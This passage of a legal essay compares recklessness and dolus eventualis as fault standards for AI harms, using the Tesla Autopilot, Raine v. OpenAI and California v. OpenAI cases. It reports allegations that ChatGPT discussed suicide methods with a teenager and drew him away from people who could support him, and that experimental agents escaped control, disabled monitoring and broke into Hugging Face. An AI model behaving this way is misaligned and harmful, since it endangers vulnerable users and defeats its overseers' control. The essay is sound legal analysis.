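Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and Tesla says a pretrial agreement sets the same limit (Electrek (2026)). The cap would lower Tesla's punitive damages only if the court applied it to Tesla's third of the losses, because three times the full $129 million is $387 million, far more than the jury awarded.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) summarises the Washington Legal Foundation's argument that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The Chamber of Commerce objected to making carmakers adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, James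 Uthmeier, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the cap, and that Alabama and Georgia joined his brief.

Tesla could have been reckless even though the driver, McGee, was mostly to blame. If Tesla knew that drivers would stop paying attention, McGee's carelessness was part of the danger it knew about. But its warnings count in its favor, because a company that tries to keep drivers attentive is not entirely ignoring the danger. The dispute is over whether those efforts were so weak, given what Tesla knew, that it consciously disregarded people's lives by continuing to sell the system in that form.

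A German court would probably find conscious negligence. On the plaintiffs' account, Tesla's managers knew that drivers misused Autopilot, but they could say they trusted the warnings to prevent crashes. A prosecutor could reply that this trust was not serious after the 2017 recommendation, but would still find it hard to prove that a particular manager had accepted a death. An Italian court would probably reach the same result, because the Turin judges regarded careless failure to control a known danger as typical negligence. Courts in both countries would therefore probably place the conduct that the Miami jury punished with $200 million in the less serious of the two main classes of fault.

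### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They alleged that the company had put user engagement before safety, and that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son, offered to help him write a note and drawn him away from people who could have supported him (Los Angeles Times (2025)).

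The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* lists claims for design defects and failure to warn, each based on both strict liability and negligence. It also includes claims for unfair competition, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died. The Raines can therefore win compensation without proving that anyone at OpenAI was reckless. The company's state of mind matters mainly for punitive damages.

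Their original complaint alleged that OpenAI had rushed the model GPT-4o to market without adequate testing. The amended version, filed on 22 October 2025, accuses the company of deliberately removing safeguards. The family's *News Alert* (2025) describes this as a change from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

The new allegations rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. According to the family, an older rule required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI told it to keep such conversations going and make users feel heard. The family alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from a list of prohibited topics. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) dates this second change to two months before Adam's death. The family says OpenAI made both changes to increase engagement.

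OpenAI first expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the case. After the amendment, it declined to discuss the details but said it continuously refined its systems to protect users (eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*). In its court answer in November 2025, it denied causing the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and got around its safety features, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI was still facing lawsuits over suicides in November 2026, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The Raine case had produced no reported verdict by then.

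Ostrovsky (2025) notes that the amendment could increase the damages. The Raines do not need to prove intentional misconduct to obtain punitive damages, however, because conscious disregard is enough in California. The word "intentional" can also mislead, since OpenAI certainly meant to change its rules, but that does not show that anyone intended or even expected a user to die. The family's lawyers have gone further in public, saying they expect to prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards "with full knowledge that they would lead to innocent deaths" (Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*).

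A finding of conscious disregard depends largely on why OpenAI changed the rules. A jury could well make that finding if managers kept suicidal users talking because long conversations were good for business. If managers instead feared that a flat refusal would leave desperate people with nobody to talk to, they were trying to reduce the risk, even if they judged it badly. Internal messages from the time, or records of what the company tested before the change, would be better evidence of the reason than the published rules.

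A German court would first have to decide whether the death counted as a killing by someone else. Helping a person who freely chooses suicide is not a crime in Germany, but a 16-year-old in crisis may not have been able to choose freely. If he was not, inadequate testing would suggest negligent killing. Removing a safeguard would amount to dolus eventualis only if the managers accepted that users might die as a result. If they knew that some users would almost certainly die, as the family's lawyers allege, the court might consider dolus directus of the second degree. It would then face Simons's objection that knowing some unidentified users will die is different from knowing that a particular person will.

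Italy has a separate offence of encouraging or assisting suicide, which requires intent. The Turin test is whether managers weighed a user's possible suicide against their goal and went ahead, and a deliberate change to the rules is better evidence of that than a rushed launch. But if the managers sincerely thought supportive conversations would save lives, both courts should find negligence at most.

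### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of AI agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and of misleading people about its precautions. No court has ruled on these allegations. The table lists them separately from OpenAI's statements.

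| Subject | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | It was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment | Experimental models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems; OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected |
| Earlier warnings | OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped | It learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it |
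| Other incidents | OpenAI disclosed only 27 publicly and refused to give investigators full details | It told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing |
| Safety promises | They misled customers and the public | It has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards |

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the number of publicly disclosed incidents. Hugging Face's own investigation found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

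One of Bonta's two legal claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and generally does not require intent or negligence. A safety promise can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. A claim that a practice is "unlawful", however, may require whatever fault is required by the law the practice allegedly broke. When setting penalties, the court must consider how wilful the misconduct was, so fault affects the amount much as it does under Article 99 of the EU AI Act.

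Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted the harm, but what it knew may matter. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes even though they knew it was hazardous. OpenAI could argue that this ruling requires actual knowledge of the danger. Bonta could answer that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years and deliberately removed some protections from its experimental models.

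The phrase "ignored or missed" shows that the grade of fault may matter little to the lawsuit. A company that ignores a warning knows about it, but one that misses it may only be careless. Bonta can allege both because neither legal claim seems to require him to choose. At a press conference, though, he said OpenAI had "disregarded public safety" and "knowingly tested potentially dangerous AI models", which is closer to alleging recklessness.

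Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up related profits, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. If the court instead counted a misleading promise separately for each of a million customers, the total could reach $5 billion. How the court counts violations may matter more than how it grades OpenAI's fault.

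In Germany and Italy, criminal liability for the break-in could depend on whether managers accepted the risk or trusted that it would not happen. Both countries' main offences of unauthorised computer access require intent. Managers had a form of intent called dolus eventualis if they saw that agents were escaping and accepted that one might break into another company. If they trusted their barriers or missed the signs, they were only negligent, which is not enough for those offences. Even if the managers had intent, a prosecutor would have to persuade the court to treat the agents' access as the managers' own act. The European Commission, which is considering an investigation of the same incident, would need to prove only negligence to impose a fine.

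### Whether measuring a risk makes a company easier to punish

If punishment depends on awareness, any internal estimate a company makes of a danger could be used as evidence against it, so a careless company that never tests may be safer from punishment than a careful one.

The worry has a basis in experience. In the 1970s Ford's crash tests exposed weaknesses in the Pinto's fuel system, and Ford sold the car without fixing them. After a Pinto caught fire in a collision, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced the award to $3.5 million, which an appeal court upheld in 1981. The tests were part of the evidence that Ford had known of the danger. In an experiment published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi found that mock jurors tended to punish a carmaker more heavily if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would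 save.

Bonta's case against OpenAI also relies heavily on the company's disclosures. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise and its admission that agents had disabled monitoring. Other AI companies may conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. But Bonta also criticises OpenAI for monitoring its agents so poorly that it learned of the attack from the victim, so he does not treat ignorance as an excuse.

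An invented example shows when a company can save money by not investigating a defect. The company correctly suspects that its product has a defect that will cause $40 million of harm. Many victims never sue, so it expects to pay only $15 million in compensation. A test would confirm the defect and show how to repair it. The repair is equally likely to cost $5 million or $30 million, and the company cannot tell which without the test. Either repair would be worth making, because it costs less than the harm. If the company finds the defect and doesn't repair it, it expects to pay $30 million in punitive damages on top of the compensation.

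| Legal rule | Average cost if it tests | Cost if it does not test | What it does | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $10 million | $15 million | Tests, and makes only the cheap repair | $20 million |
| Punitive damages for known defects | $17.5 million | $15 million | Does not test | $40 million |
| Punitive damages for deliberate ignorance too | $17.5 million | $25 million | Tests, and always repairs | None |

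If the company owes only compensation, it tests because it might find a cheap repair, but if the repair costs $30 million it pays the victims instead. Punitive damages for known defects would make even the expensive repair worthwhile once the company had run the test. But they also make testing more expensive than not testing, so the company doesn't test and never finds the cheap repair. The last row assumes that a company that deliberately avoids testing expects to pay $10 million in punitive damages, which is enough to make testing the cheaper choice.

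With these numbers, the company does better by not testing, because testing would force it to make an expensive repair. If repairs are usually cheap, or most victims sue, a company has good reason to test under any of the rules. Testing can also prevent accidents that would ruin the company's reputation, and a record of problems found and fixed is good evidence that the company did not disregard the danger.

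American courts already punish some deliberate ignorance through the doctrine of wilful blindness. The US Supreme Court explained in a 2011 patent case that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. The law then treats the defendant as knowing the fact. A manager who cancels a safety test because engineers expect it to go badly could meet this standard, but one who never wondered whether the product was dangerous would not.

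Juries can sometimes go further and treat a failure to test as conscious disregard in itself. In 1985 a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against a tampon manufacturer that had tested its product inadequately despite complaints from users. The complaints mattered because they had alerted the company to a possible danger. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Florida's attorney general similarly alleges that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, according to Barmann.

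German law has less need for a separate doctrine for companies that suspect a danger. A manager who suspects that a product could kill someone and refuses to check has little basis for seriously trusting that no one will die, which is the trust that would rule out dolus eventualis. Italian prosecutors would find it harder to prove intent, because the Joint Sections held that acting with an unresolved doubt does not by itself prove acceptance of the outcome. Neither country's courts would find intent if the manager never thought of the danger.

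Lawmakers can close much of the remaining gap by requiring companies to look for dangers. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them and assess their risks. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. American regulators require carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot. If a company breaks such a duty, an authority can penalise it without proving what a missing test would have shown.

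A duty to test works only if the tests are good. A company could choose an easy test, or stop as soon as the results looked acceptable, and then present the results as proof that it had been careful. Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying what a test must cover or by letting outsiders run it. Legislators could also lower the penalty for companies that find a danger and fix it promptly, while keeping the full penalty for those that find one and do nothing.

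## Which scheme fits probabilistic decisions better

Managers can use test results to estimate how often an AI system will hurt someone. Lawmakers still have to decide whether courts should apply recklessness or dolus eventualis to managers who release the system after reading those results. Some scholars doubt that either standard suits AI.

### The case for recklessness

To find recklessness, a court has to establish what risk the managers knew of and whether it was worth taking. Managers consider the same questions when they release a system with a measured error rate, which means much of the evidence already exists. A test report gives the rate, an e-mail shows who received it, and minutes record the alternatives. Managers can use the same documents to show that the risk was small or that a delay would have been more dangerous.

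The court can also ignore differences in temperament. If an anxious engineer and a cheerful colleague read the same report and took the same unjustified risk, both were reckless, even if only the anxious one had accepted that somebody might get hurt.

One objection is that the words "substantial", "unjustifiable" and "gross" hide a value judgement. Suppose a carmaker's braking software fails to prevent the deaths of ten drivers and two pedestrians a year. Tests suggest that a new version would reduce drivers' deaths to four but increase pedestrians' deaths to five, for a total of nine instead of twelve. The tests cannot settle whether the carmaker may save six of its customers if three more people who never bought its cars die as a result, and two juries might disagree. On the usual reading of the Model Penal Code, the carmaker's managers must be aware of the risk, but the jury decides whether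 it was justified, so the managers' sincere belief that they chose well is not a complete defence.

Continental courts must also make this judgement when they decide whether a risk was permitted or how careful a manufacturer had to be. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for having regulators set acceptable error rates in advance than for preferring dolus eventualis.

Duff's objection is harder to answer. He argues that recklessness covers both people who do not care about a harm and people who hope to avoid it. A judge can give a lighter sentence to a manager who tried to repair a product than to one who did not care, but both are convicted of the same offence.

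### The case for dolus eventualis

Continental law distinguishes these two managers at conviction, and a court can do so without direct evidence of what either was thinking. Several of the indicators the Italian judges listed after the Turin fire, such as repeated conduct and the person's goal, leave traces in company files. Ignored warnings are another clue.

The leather spray case is an early example of German judges finding intent in a company's handling of a dangerous product. Around 1980, people who had used a German company's sprays reported breathing problems, and some developed fluid on the lungs. The managing directors met in May 1981 and decided to improve the warnings on the cans instead of recalling the sprays. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld convictions for intentionally injuring people who fell ill after that meeting. For earlier injuries, the directors were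 at most negligent. Nobody had identified the harmful ingredient, but the court held that prosecutors only had to show that the sprays caused the illness. It also rejected the excuse that the other directors would have outvoted any one director who sought a recall.

The case suggests that courts could find dolus eventualis if an AI company kept selling a system after reports of injuries, even if nobody could explain why the system failed. It is a weaker guide to a first release, because the directors knew people had already fallen ill, whereas managers who approve a new system may have only a predicted rate of injury.

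Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, doubts that a prediction is enough for intent. Intent requires the offender to foresee the harm, and people who do not understand how a system works may have only an abstract idea that it could hurt someone. This argument applies better to a hospital that buys a system than to its developer. A developer whose tests show that a system overlooks one tumour in 50 has a fairly specific idea of the harm, even if it cannot predict which patients will suffer it.

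Acceptance of a risk is also easy to disguise. A company's lawyers could advise managers to write "we are confident that the safeguards will work" in every approval. A court might disbelieve the statement if the tests contradicted it, but it would still help the defence. It would do little to defeat a charge of recklessness, because the managers' confidence would not make an unreasonable risk reasonable.

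A test based on attitude is also harder to apply to companies. Say a board of five votes unanimously to release a system. Two directors accept that it may kill someone, two trust a new filter, and the fifth has not read the report. Germany convicts only individuals, so the vote could make the first two guilty of an intentional offence and the other three guilty of negligence at most. A court that can convict the company itself must decide whose attitude counts, or how to combine all five. Recklessness raises a similar problem, but it is easier to piece together from records what a company knew than what it accepted.

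The attitude is even harder to identify in an AI model. In the invented example of two systems that took the same risk, the answer could depend on which theory of dolus eventualis a lawyer chose.

### Experiments on judging states of mind

Both schemes rely on judges or jurors to classify what somebody else was thinking. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) tested whether ordinary people can do this using the Model Penal Code's grades of fault. Participants read short scenarios in which someone caused harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or without fault, and rated how much punishment the person deserved. Some participants also received the Code's definitions. They were reasonably good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct, but much worse at telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct, and they tended to punish those two alike.

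The ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds* reports that the researchers concluded their results largely supported the Code, but suggested better jury instructions, new definitions, or even abandoning the distinction between knowledge and recklessness. That distinction, which jurors find hardest, is especially important for large fleets of automated cars, because jurors would have to decide whether the maker had knowledge or was only reckless.

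For *The Language of Mens Rea* (2014), Ginther, Shen and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 people. They rewrote the Code's definitions and varied the phrases that signalled what a character was thinking. Even small changes in wording could significantly affect people's judgements, so the researchers questioned whether instructions based on the Code are good enough.

*Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018) reports six studies of how people judge what a defendant knew, such as whether a briefcase contained drugs. Jury-eligible Americans applied the Code's grades largely as its drafters had assumed. They also tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislators and courts usually require knowledge. This somewhat supports recklessness as a threshold for liability, although public opinion alone cannot show that the threshold is fair.

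In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, Mott and Solomon (2026) found that people apply "knowingly" and "recklessly" more narrowly after seeing concepts that contrast with them. If the same holds in court, jurors who hear only the definition of recklessness may find more defendants reckless than jurors who also learn what knowledge and negligence mean.

Professional judges make mistakes too. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme was certain to harm the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it was certain to help, 23% said he had helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how people felt about the result.

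In 2017 Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde published a similar experiment with professional judges in France. The judges were also more willing to call a side effect intentional if it was bad, and more willing still if it was very bad. This is a particular concern for dolus eventualis, because a judge who has seen photographs of a fatal accident may conclude that the defendant accepted the risk, when the same evidence would have suggested carelessness if the result had been a broken window.

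Hindsight bias can also affect judgments of recklessness. Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń later ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. People who learned that a risky act had ended in harm thought the harm had been more probable, and they blamed the person more. Some of the remedies the researchers tried reduced the effect. An error rate that a company recorded before the accident might also help, because it gives jurors a figure that hindsight cannot change, but they could still misjudge whether the risk was reasonable.

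In an experiment published in 2021, Stuart and Kneer had 513 participants read about an agent that knowingly ran a risk of serious harm. The agent was a person, a group such as a company, or a robot controlled by AI, and the harm either occurred or did not. Participants attributed fairly similar levels of recklessness and blame to all three kinds of agent.

In a companion experiment, 347 people judged a case in which an AI system risked poisoning people with a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system seemed, the more blame participants shifted to it from its human user. A jury might make the same mistake and shift blame from a manager to an AI system, even though it cannot convict the system.

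Observers may struggle to tell whether someone knew a fact or knew only that it might be true, but the difference is real. *Detecting Mens Rea in the Brain*, by Jones, Montague and Yaffe, describes an experiment in which 40 people in a brain scanner decided whether to carry a suitcase. Sometimes they knew it held contraband, and sometimes they knew only that it might. A machine-learning program could distinguish the two states from the scans, though its success depended on the order in which people received the information. A prosecutor, however, will not have a scan of the manager's brain from the day of the release.

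These experiments support the common-law scheme only in part, because none of them asked participants to distinguish accepting a harm from trusting that it would not happen. They therefore do not show whether continental judges draw that line any better than jurors separate knowledge from recklessness. Most of the scenarios also stated what the character was thinking. A real court has to infer this from messages, test reports and witnesses, and jurors discuss the evidence before they decide.

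### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

In 1998 negotiators from both traditions had to agree on one standard of fault for the International Criminal Court. Article 30 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. Under the article, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

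An earlier draft included an optional definition of recklessness that drew on both traditions. It required a person to be aware of a risk, know that the risk was highly unreasonable to take, and be indifferent to whether the harm occurred. The negotiators dropped it, and the final text mentions neither recklessness nor dolus eventualis, so the judges had to decide whether Article 30 covered either.

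The judges who included dolus eventualis in the Lubanga case in 2007 made its proof depend on the size of the risk. If the risk was substantial, they could infer that the suspect accepted the result from his decision to go ahead. If the risk was low, the suspect must have clearly or expressly accepted the result. For an AI system that rarely fails, this rule would require evidence such as an e-mail in which a manager wrote that a few deaths were tolerable.

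Another pre-trial chamber rejected dolus eventualis in 2009, in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. It reasoned that the treaty uses the word "will" for the occurrence of a consequence, and that negotiators could have written "may" if they had wanted to include mere risks. The judges who convicted Lubanga in 2012 also concluded that the negotiators had deliberately excluded dolus eventualis and recklessness. In 2014 the Appeals Chamber confirmed that the accused must foresee the consequence as virtually certain. The ICC's standard is therefore close to English oblique intent and to dolus directus of the second degree.

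The treaty does punish some lesser fault. Under Article 28, military commanders can be responsible for their forces' crimes if they should have known about them, which is a form of negligence. Civilian superiors are responsible if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated them, which is closer to recklessness. The negotiators thus agreed on lower standards for people with a defined role and a duty to supervise others.

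Article 30 does not settle whether a court should consider an AI targeting program's strikes separately or together. Suppose the program mistakes civilians for fighters in 2% of strikes. A commander who orders one strike runs a serious risk of killing civilians but is not virtually certain to do so. Over 1,000 strikes, the program will make about 20 such mistakes, and the chance that it makes none is negligible. A prosecutor might argue that the commander knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the court must consider each strike separately. Even if the prosecutor were right, some war crimes require more, such as an attack deliberately directed at civilians.

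The compromise is weak evidence that the middle grades are unsuitable for AI, because the ICC tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, where a narrow definition of intent is easier to defend than in a law on product safety. But the compromise does show that a common definition of those grades is hard to agree on. The Council of Europe, whose members include countries from both traditions, now wants a "common minimum" for criminal liability involving AI so that its members can help each other with investigations. They could agree more easily on safety duties than on what it means to accept a risk.

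### Objective standards for AI

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) reject both traditional schemes for AI programs. They argue that current programs lack human intentions, so laws that require intent might protect companies that replace people with machines. They would treat a program as a risky agent working for a person or company and hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard.

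One proposal uses two methods. Where necessary, a court would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. In other cases where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, a court would examine whether the people behind the program had designed, maintained and used it with reasonable care. If the law already sets a stricter standard for people, that standard would also apply to AI. For example, a company that uses a program to manage clients' investments might owe them the same loyalty and care as a human adviser.

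Ayres and Balkin think that the law sometimes requires proof of a person's state of mind to protect human freedom. In American law, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Without this rule, people might be afraid to join public debate, but a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

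If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, a court would therefore compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than to a careless journalist. Its developer would have to choose training data carefully, test and filter the output, and warn users. If the user who typed the question then published the answer, the ordinary rules would mostly apply, because the user is a person.

One of the first American cases of this kind shows that an objective standard does not guarantee compensation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had given a journalist a false report that Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, finding among other things that Walters had not shown negligence, since the company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them.

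Ayres and Balkin also apply their approach to copyright. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, but a program cannot infringe wilfully. Ayres and Balkin would let a company claim fair use, a defence for certain kinds of copying, only if it had taken reasonable steps such as filtering out copied text. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2023 applied a similar idea to securities law. It would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for violations involving AI, but protected anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

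Their first method is the weaker of the two. They support it with a rule from tort law, under which people intend results that they know are certain or substantially certain. But far more results are foreseeable than are substantially certain. Almost every developer can foresee some errors, so under this method a court could treat ordinary accidents as intended harm, however careful the developer had been.

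The argument about freedom also applies better to programs than to their makers. An engineer, unlike a program, may fear prison, and might abandon a useful medical product if every unreasonable mistake could lead to a conviction. Ayres and Balkin's main examples are private claims, where the defendant pays damages, and their case is much stronger there than in criminal law.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts should look beyond objective standards. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed new strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's actions as intentional. This treatment would apply only for particular legal purposes and would not make the agent a legal person. The factors could help a court distinguish an agent that found a harmful method by chance from one that kept returning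 to it. But a court would still need separate evidence before blaming a manager for the agent's goals.

### The Penal Law association's resolutions

Criminal lawyers have been more reluctant to give up personal fault. The International Association of Penal Law (AIDP) approved resolutions on AI at its Paris congress in June 2024. Its members had drafted and adopted them at earlier meetings, including those in Siracusa in 2022 and Bucharest in 2023.

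The resolutions reject criminal liability for AI systems themselves, because a machine without self-awareness cannot deserve punishment or be deterred by it. They call for action against the people and companies behind the systems, but only as a last resort, after regulators have set technical standards. Negligence would still require that the person could have foreseen and avoided the offence. The resolutions recommend holding companies liable for poor organisation, even if nobody can identify a guilty employee, and they oppose punishment without fault.

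The AIDP did not think legislators needed to change the grades of fault for offences against life and health, but it warned that some countries punish negligence only where a provision expressly says so, and might have to add new offences. When many people contribute to a complex system, proving that they were aware of a possible harm at the design stage will usually be "extremely difficult". This is a strong objection to relying on dolus eventualis or recklessness, since both require awareness. The objection is weaker for managers who approve a release after testing is complete.

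Picotti, who led the work on the Siracusa resolution, argues in *Categorie tradizionali del diritto penale e intelligenza artificiale* that negligence could cover unpredictable systems, because it is enough if the harm belongs to a type of risk that the developer had to assess. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until what remains is acceptable. Picotti sees this requirement as a legal basis for permitted risk, and the Act's other duties as a source of rules whose breach may be negligent.

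Sachoulidou is more doubtful, though she still favours regulation. If a system's own learning made the harm unpredictable, she thinks criminal law should accept a gap in responsibility instead of stretching negligence to fill it. She also worries that companies will help write the technical standards and may keep them cheap to meet. New offences of endangering people would spare prosecutors from proving that a particular decision caused an injury, but she warns that they might punish too much and discourage useful systems.

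Picotti's approach is more convincing for risks that a developer could have listed beforehand. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* similarly argues that, under American negligence law, a developer should not escape liability merely because the path to the harm was new or obscure. Sachoulidou's caution matters more if the type of harm is also new, because "harm caused by AI" is too broad a category to show that anyone was careless.

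Other critics question the AIDP's whole approach. In *Răspunderea penală în contextul revoluției inteligenței artificiale*, Duțu complains that its work lacks depth, draws too little on other disciplines and moves too slowly for the technology. The congress approved the resolutions almost two years after they were adopted in Siracusa, and ChatGPT appeared in between. But legislators cannot rewrite the general rules of criminal law for every new model, so some slowness is reasonable. In *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Canato (2025) argues that individual criminal liability will often be unworkable and proposes strict liability outside criminal law. This is compatible with much of the AIDP's position, which opposed strict criminal liability but recommended civil remedies.

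### Weighing the standards

Recklessness is the better threshold for criminal liability when a person knows a system's error rate and releases it anyway. It fits the decision the person made, which was to accept a particular risk in exchange for a particular benefit. A court can check much of the prosecution's case against documents, and managers gain no advantage from having been hopeful rather than worried. The main drawback is that a jury has to judge whether the risk was reasonable. Regulators can narrow that judgement by publishing standards for reasonable risk, which they cannot do for sincere trust that no harm will occur.

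Dolus eventualis is better for deciding how severely to punish. Managers who would have gone ahead whatever the harm deserve a heavier sentence than managers who tried to prevent it and misjudged the remaining danger. A legislature could combine the two schemes by making recklessness the basic offence and proven indifference an aggravating factor. American law already does something similar when it treats a reckless killing with extreme indifference as murder. If the evidence of the defendant's attitude was unclear, the court could still convict of the basic offence and would not have to choose between intent and negligence, as German courts must.

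Continental countries have reasons to resist this combination, which would be a large change for them. Many more people who sincerely expected no harm would become criminals, including some whom German law now leaves to civil courts and regulators. A country that considers prison appropriate only for the worst conduct may reasonably prefer its current rule. The case for recklessness is also weaker if a legislature defines it so loosely that any foreseeable error counts.

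Neither standard covers managers who never learned the error rate because nobody measured it. Ayres and Balkin's reasonable care and the AIDP's idea of poor organisation work better for them, because a court can ask what the company should have checked. Objective standards also suit compensation and regulatory fines, which are partly meant to make a company pay for or correct the risks it creates. They are a poor substitute for personal fault when the penalty is prison. A careless engineer may release the same software as one who knowingly exposes people to an unjustified danger, but only the second knew of the danger and could have stopped because of it.
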